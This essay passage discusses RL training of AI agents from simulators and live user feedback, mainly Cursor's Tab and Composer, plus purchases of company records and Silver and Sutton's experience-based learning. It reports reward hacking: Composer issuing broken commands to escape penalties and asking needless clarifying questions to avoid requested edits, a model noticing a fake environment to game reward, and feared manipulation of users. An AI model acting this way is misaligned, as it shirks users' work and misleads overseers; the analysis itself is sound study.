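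*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual proof overestimates how much a simulator's errors compound. Suppose a simulator responds wrongly 1 percent of the time and each step is worth one point. The usual proof adds 1 percent for each step to get the chance that the simulation has gone off course by then. Summed over the whole task, this gives a possible error of 2.1 points for 20 steps and 201 points for 200 steps, more than the 200 points available. It counts some failures twice, because a simulation that has already gone off course can't go off course again. Without the double counting, the possible errors are 2.0 and 114 points. Scores on long tasks can still be very misleading, and some researchers who train models in simulators learned from data keep each practice run under 10 steps.

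Training can make a simulator less accurate than when its builders checked it. RL moves a model towards anything that scores well, including rare situations in which the simulator is badly wrong. A second version of the lemma accounts for this with a separate term, which grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from the behaviour that produced the simulator's data. A copy of a sales program might respond correctly to everything an employee would normally do and still fail when a model does something no employee would try.

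The model may also behave differently in the simulator. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, a researcher at the code-editor company Cursor, says a model can sometimes work out that its environment is fake and then try tricks to earn a better reward.

### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor has gone further than most companies in training models on how people use them. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company uses programmers' reactions to these suggestions to train the model.

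In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance earns -0.15. The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25 percent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

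The method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, because it may no longer make the choices that users reacted to in an old version. So Cursor releases a model, records what users accept, adjusts the weights and releases it again. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, rather than how to write better code. An expert would have struggled to write a rubric for this, since the right choice depends on what a particular programmer was about to do.

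Acceptance is an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub, which makes the rival tool Copilot, originally trained its model to maximise the acceptance rate. It concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

### An agent that learns from its users

Cursor's Composer models are agents that carry out whole programming tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor first continued its pretraining, mainly on code, then used RL on programming tasks in simulations of real Cursor sessions. RL raised both the model's average score and the score of its best attempt out of several. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL did more than make known solutions more frequent,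 though in earlier studies the base model overtook the RL version only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

Cursor can simulate the computer in these sessions more easily than it can simulate the person using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) gives this as the main reason for also training on real use. In each round, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for any loss of ability and releases it.

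In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. These are modest improvements to a model that had already learned to program from pretraining and simulated tasks. The measures are also close to the signals Cursor uses for training, so the gains are weak evidence that the code improved in ways users didn't notice.

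Composer also learned two ways to cheat. In one, it issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file, so these attempts brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples as failures.

In the other case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Tab's reward has the same structure, since making no suggestion earns zero and a bad suggestion earns less. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back bad suggestions, but Composer was avoiding work that users had asked it to do. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

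Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is more likely in real use because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores the data. They also argue that it is harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get something done complain, whereas a simulated grader just gives a higher score. This is convincing for faults that users notice quickly, but an edit with a hidden security flaw could stay in the code for months and count as a success.

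### Why programming came first

Feedback on an edit suggested by Composer usually arrives within an hour. The user can judge the result, the editor records the reaction automatically, and a bad edit does little harm because the programmer can reject or reverse it. In the correction bound, $u$ is small. If Cursor accidentally releases a slightly worse model, it can therefore replace that model the same day.

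By a rough calculation, this would be much harder in medicine. Suppose 80 percent of Composer's edits normally stay in the code. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.28 percent relative improvement, Cursor would need about 7,300 edits from each of two versions. In the larger Penda trial, treatment failed for about 2 percent of patients. Detecting the same relative improvement in that rate would take almost 1.5 million patients in each group. Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so testing one update would take more than seven years.

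A clinic could use a more frequent signal, such as whether an officer follows the advice. But officers at Penda often rejected good advice, so a model trained on their reactions might learn to stop giving it. If a law firm rewarded a model for drafts its partners approved, it would be training the model on expert opinion, which a lab can also buy.

Even in programming, the feedback loop will slow down as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on agents only once every few hours, or less often. Each user response will then provide more information, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work, but Cursor will get fewer responses.

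### Buying records of real work

Companies that lack Cursor's supply of user reactions can buy or borrow examples of real work. OpenAI and the vendor Handshake have asked contractors to upload work from past or current jobs, along with the original request, and given them a tool to remove confidential details. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes the purpose as training and testing, while *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) mentions only testing.

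Other buyers want a whole company's records. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, which had stopped flying in May. Bomey (2026) reports in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* that Google agreed to pay $10 million for about 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages, spreadsheets, audits and project documents. Mercor was the next-highest bidder at $7.5 million. A third party is to remove personal information before Google receives the data. The sale still needed a judge's approval on 11 November, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026).

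Start-ups are selling records too. Eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, Mercor wrote to Warmly's founder and offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts. He declined, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* ("$300,000 offered! AI has started 'eating' failed companies' chat logs", 2026). Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) reports that SimpleClosure, a firm that helps start-ups shut down, has handled more than 150 sales of such records since April, and that 47 percent of its deals now include code or data.

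| Records | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spirit Airlines' internal data | $10 million | Google won the auction |
| Warmly's internal data | Up to $300,000 | Founder declined |
| A failed crypto start-up's code | About $25,000 | Sold |
| The same start-up's workspace data | Probably about $15,000 | Sold, payment pending |

Brokers have quoted other companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million. In their pitches, they also cite more than $45 billion in lab spending on private data, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The brokers are trying to persuade companies to sell, and their spending figure is more than seven times the combined annual revenue of the large data vendors.

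Labs can also work with the companies that make professional software. Barber and Denain mention partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think these partners often help build environments or tasks, though the terms are not public. A software maker knows the unusual cases in its product better than an outside vendor that copies the product. Some companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

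### What real records add

The Chinese report gives an example of what buyers hope to find. An IT ticket says that an employee can't log in. Engineers discuss possible causes in a chat, an email records the solution, and the code history contains the change that fixed it. A clean demonstration would usually contain only that change. The chat also shows people guessing wrong and recovering, which is missing from the training data when a model is trained only on experts' successful solutions.

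Real requests are also vaguer than those in most tests. Cursor built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' sessions with AI agents. The median task description is 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests Cursor examined. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two of those tests. In one task, the user complains that a program reported failure even though its second and third attempts had worked. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in another tool that translates the code, a combination that someone inventing a task might not think of.

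The demand therefore suggests that buyers find something missing from invented tasks. But no company has published a test comparing models trained on real records with models trained on alternatives, and the low price could also explain the demand. Google's bid works out at about 1.7 cents a message, and sellers in bankruptcy have little reason to hold out for more. The same $10 million would buy 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or about 67,000 hours from a banker at $150 an hour. At those prices, a lab might buy the records for variety even if it expected only a small benefit.

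Records have limits that real use doesn't. They show how employees recovered from their own mistakes, but a model makes different ones. Spirit's old inboxes can't show what would have happened if an employee had sent a different reply. The records often don't show whether a decision was right, and Spirit's pricing models come from an airline that failed. To use records for RL, a developer has to build an environment around them and decide what counts as success. Surge AI buys records for this purpose.

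Foody wrote in November 2026 that an agent needs to know both how a task is done and how a particular company does it, and that no model inherently has this knowledge. Mercor also has an obvious business reason to say this, because it wants to depend less on AI labs. It now offers to test agents on a customer's own workflows and to train an open model for that customer. If companies pay for this repeatedly, it will be evidence that much of their work depends on knowledge specific to the company.

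### Continual learning in late 2026

Continual learning means that a system improves lastingly from its own experience after release. By that definition it already exists, since Cursor updates Composer's weights every few hours in response to use. But Cursor pools the reactions of a great many users to make small changes to a model they all share. If one programmer explains a company's naming rules to Composer, these updates are unlikely to teach the model to follow them at that company the next week. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or kinds of work.

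A user can achieve something similar by giving the model written notes, which take effect immediately and don't change the weights. Composer 2 also writes summaries for itself during long tasks. Cursor trains the summaries along with the rest of the model's work, so the model becomes less likely to write summaries that leave out vital information. The summaries help the model continue a long task, but they improve later tasks only through this training.

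Post-training for a single company, which Mercor offers, does change a model's weights to suit that company's needs. But it requires a project with its own data and tests, so it is more like sending an employee on a course than like learning on the job. No model yet learns a lasting skill from a few experiences in one workplace without forgetting other skills. In November 2026, Patel still thought that current models lacked the basic abilities for this.

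### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that experience should become the main source of training data. They say that AI has used up much of the best human data and that imitation can't produce discoveries people haven't made. They point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

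They want agents to learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations, and to take their rewards from measured results. For example, a health assistant's rewards might depend on a person's heart rate and sleep. This directly challenges rubrics, because when an expert scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the model learns what the expert believes will work. If a better plan looks wrong to experts, training will discourage it, however many of them a lab hires.

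The argument is strong where experience is quick and easy to gather, as it is for AlphaProof, whose checker gives exact and immediate results. Most professional work is more like the clinic that needs seven years to test one update. Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world takes time and suggest that this could naturally slow AI progress. In fields where results take years, developers would still have to rely on expert opinion while they wait.

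Silver and Sutton propose that users set broad goals and that the system adjust its reward when people are dissatisfied. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that this leaves the central problem unsolved, because a very capable agent could earn more reward by deceiving or manipulating people than by helping them. Composer's clarifying questions were a harmless example of earning reward without helping. Cursor could correct them because it saw the number of edits fall, but there might be no such sign if a health assistant learned to make users report feeling better without improving their health.

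To learn from experience, an agent also needs to succeed occasionally, whether it works in an office or a simulator. Today's agents can achieve their first successes because they were trained on human text and demonstrations. Composer was trained on both before any user's reaction changed its weights. Silver and Sutton don't propose discarding human data, so they disagree with the buyers of expert data mainly about how far a model can get before it has to learn from results.
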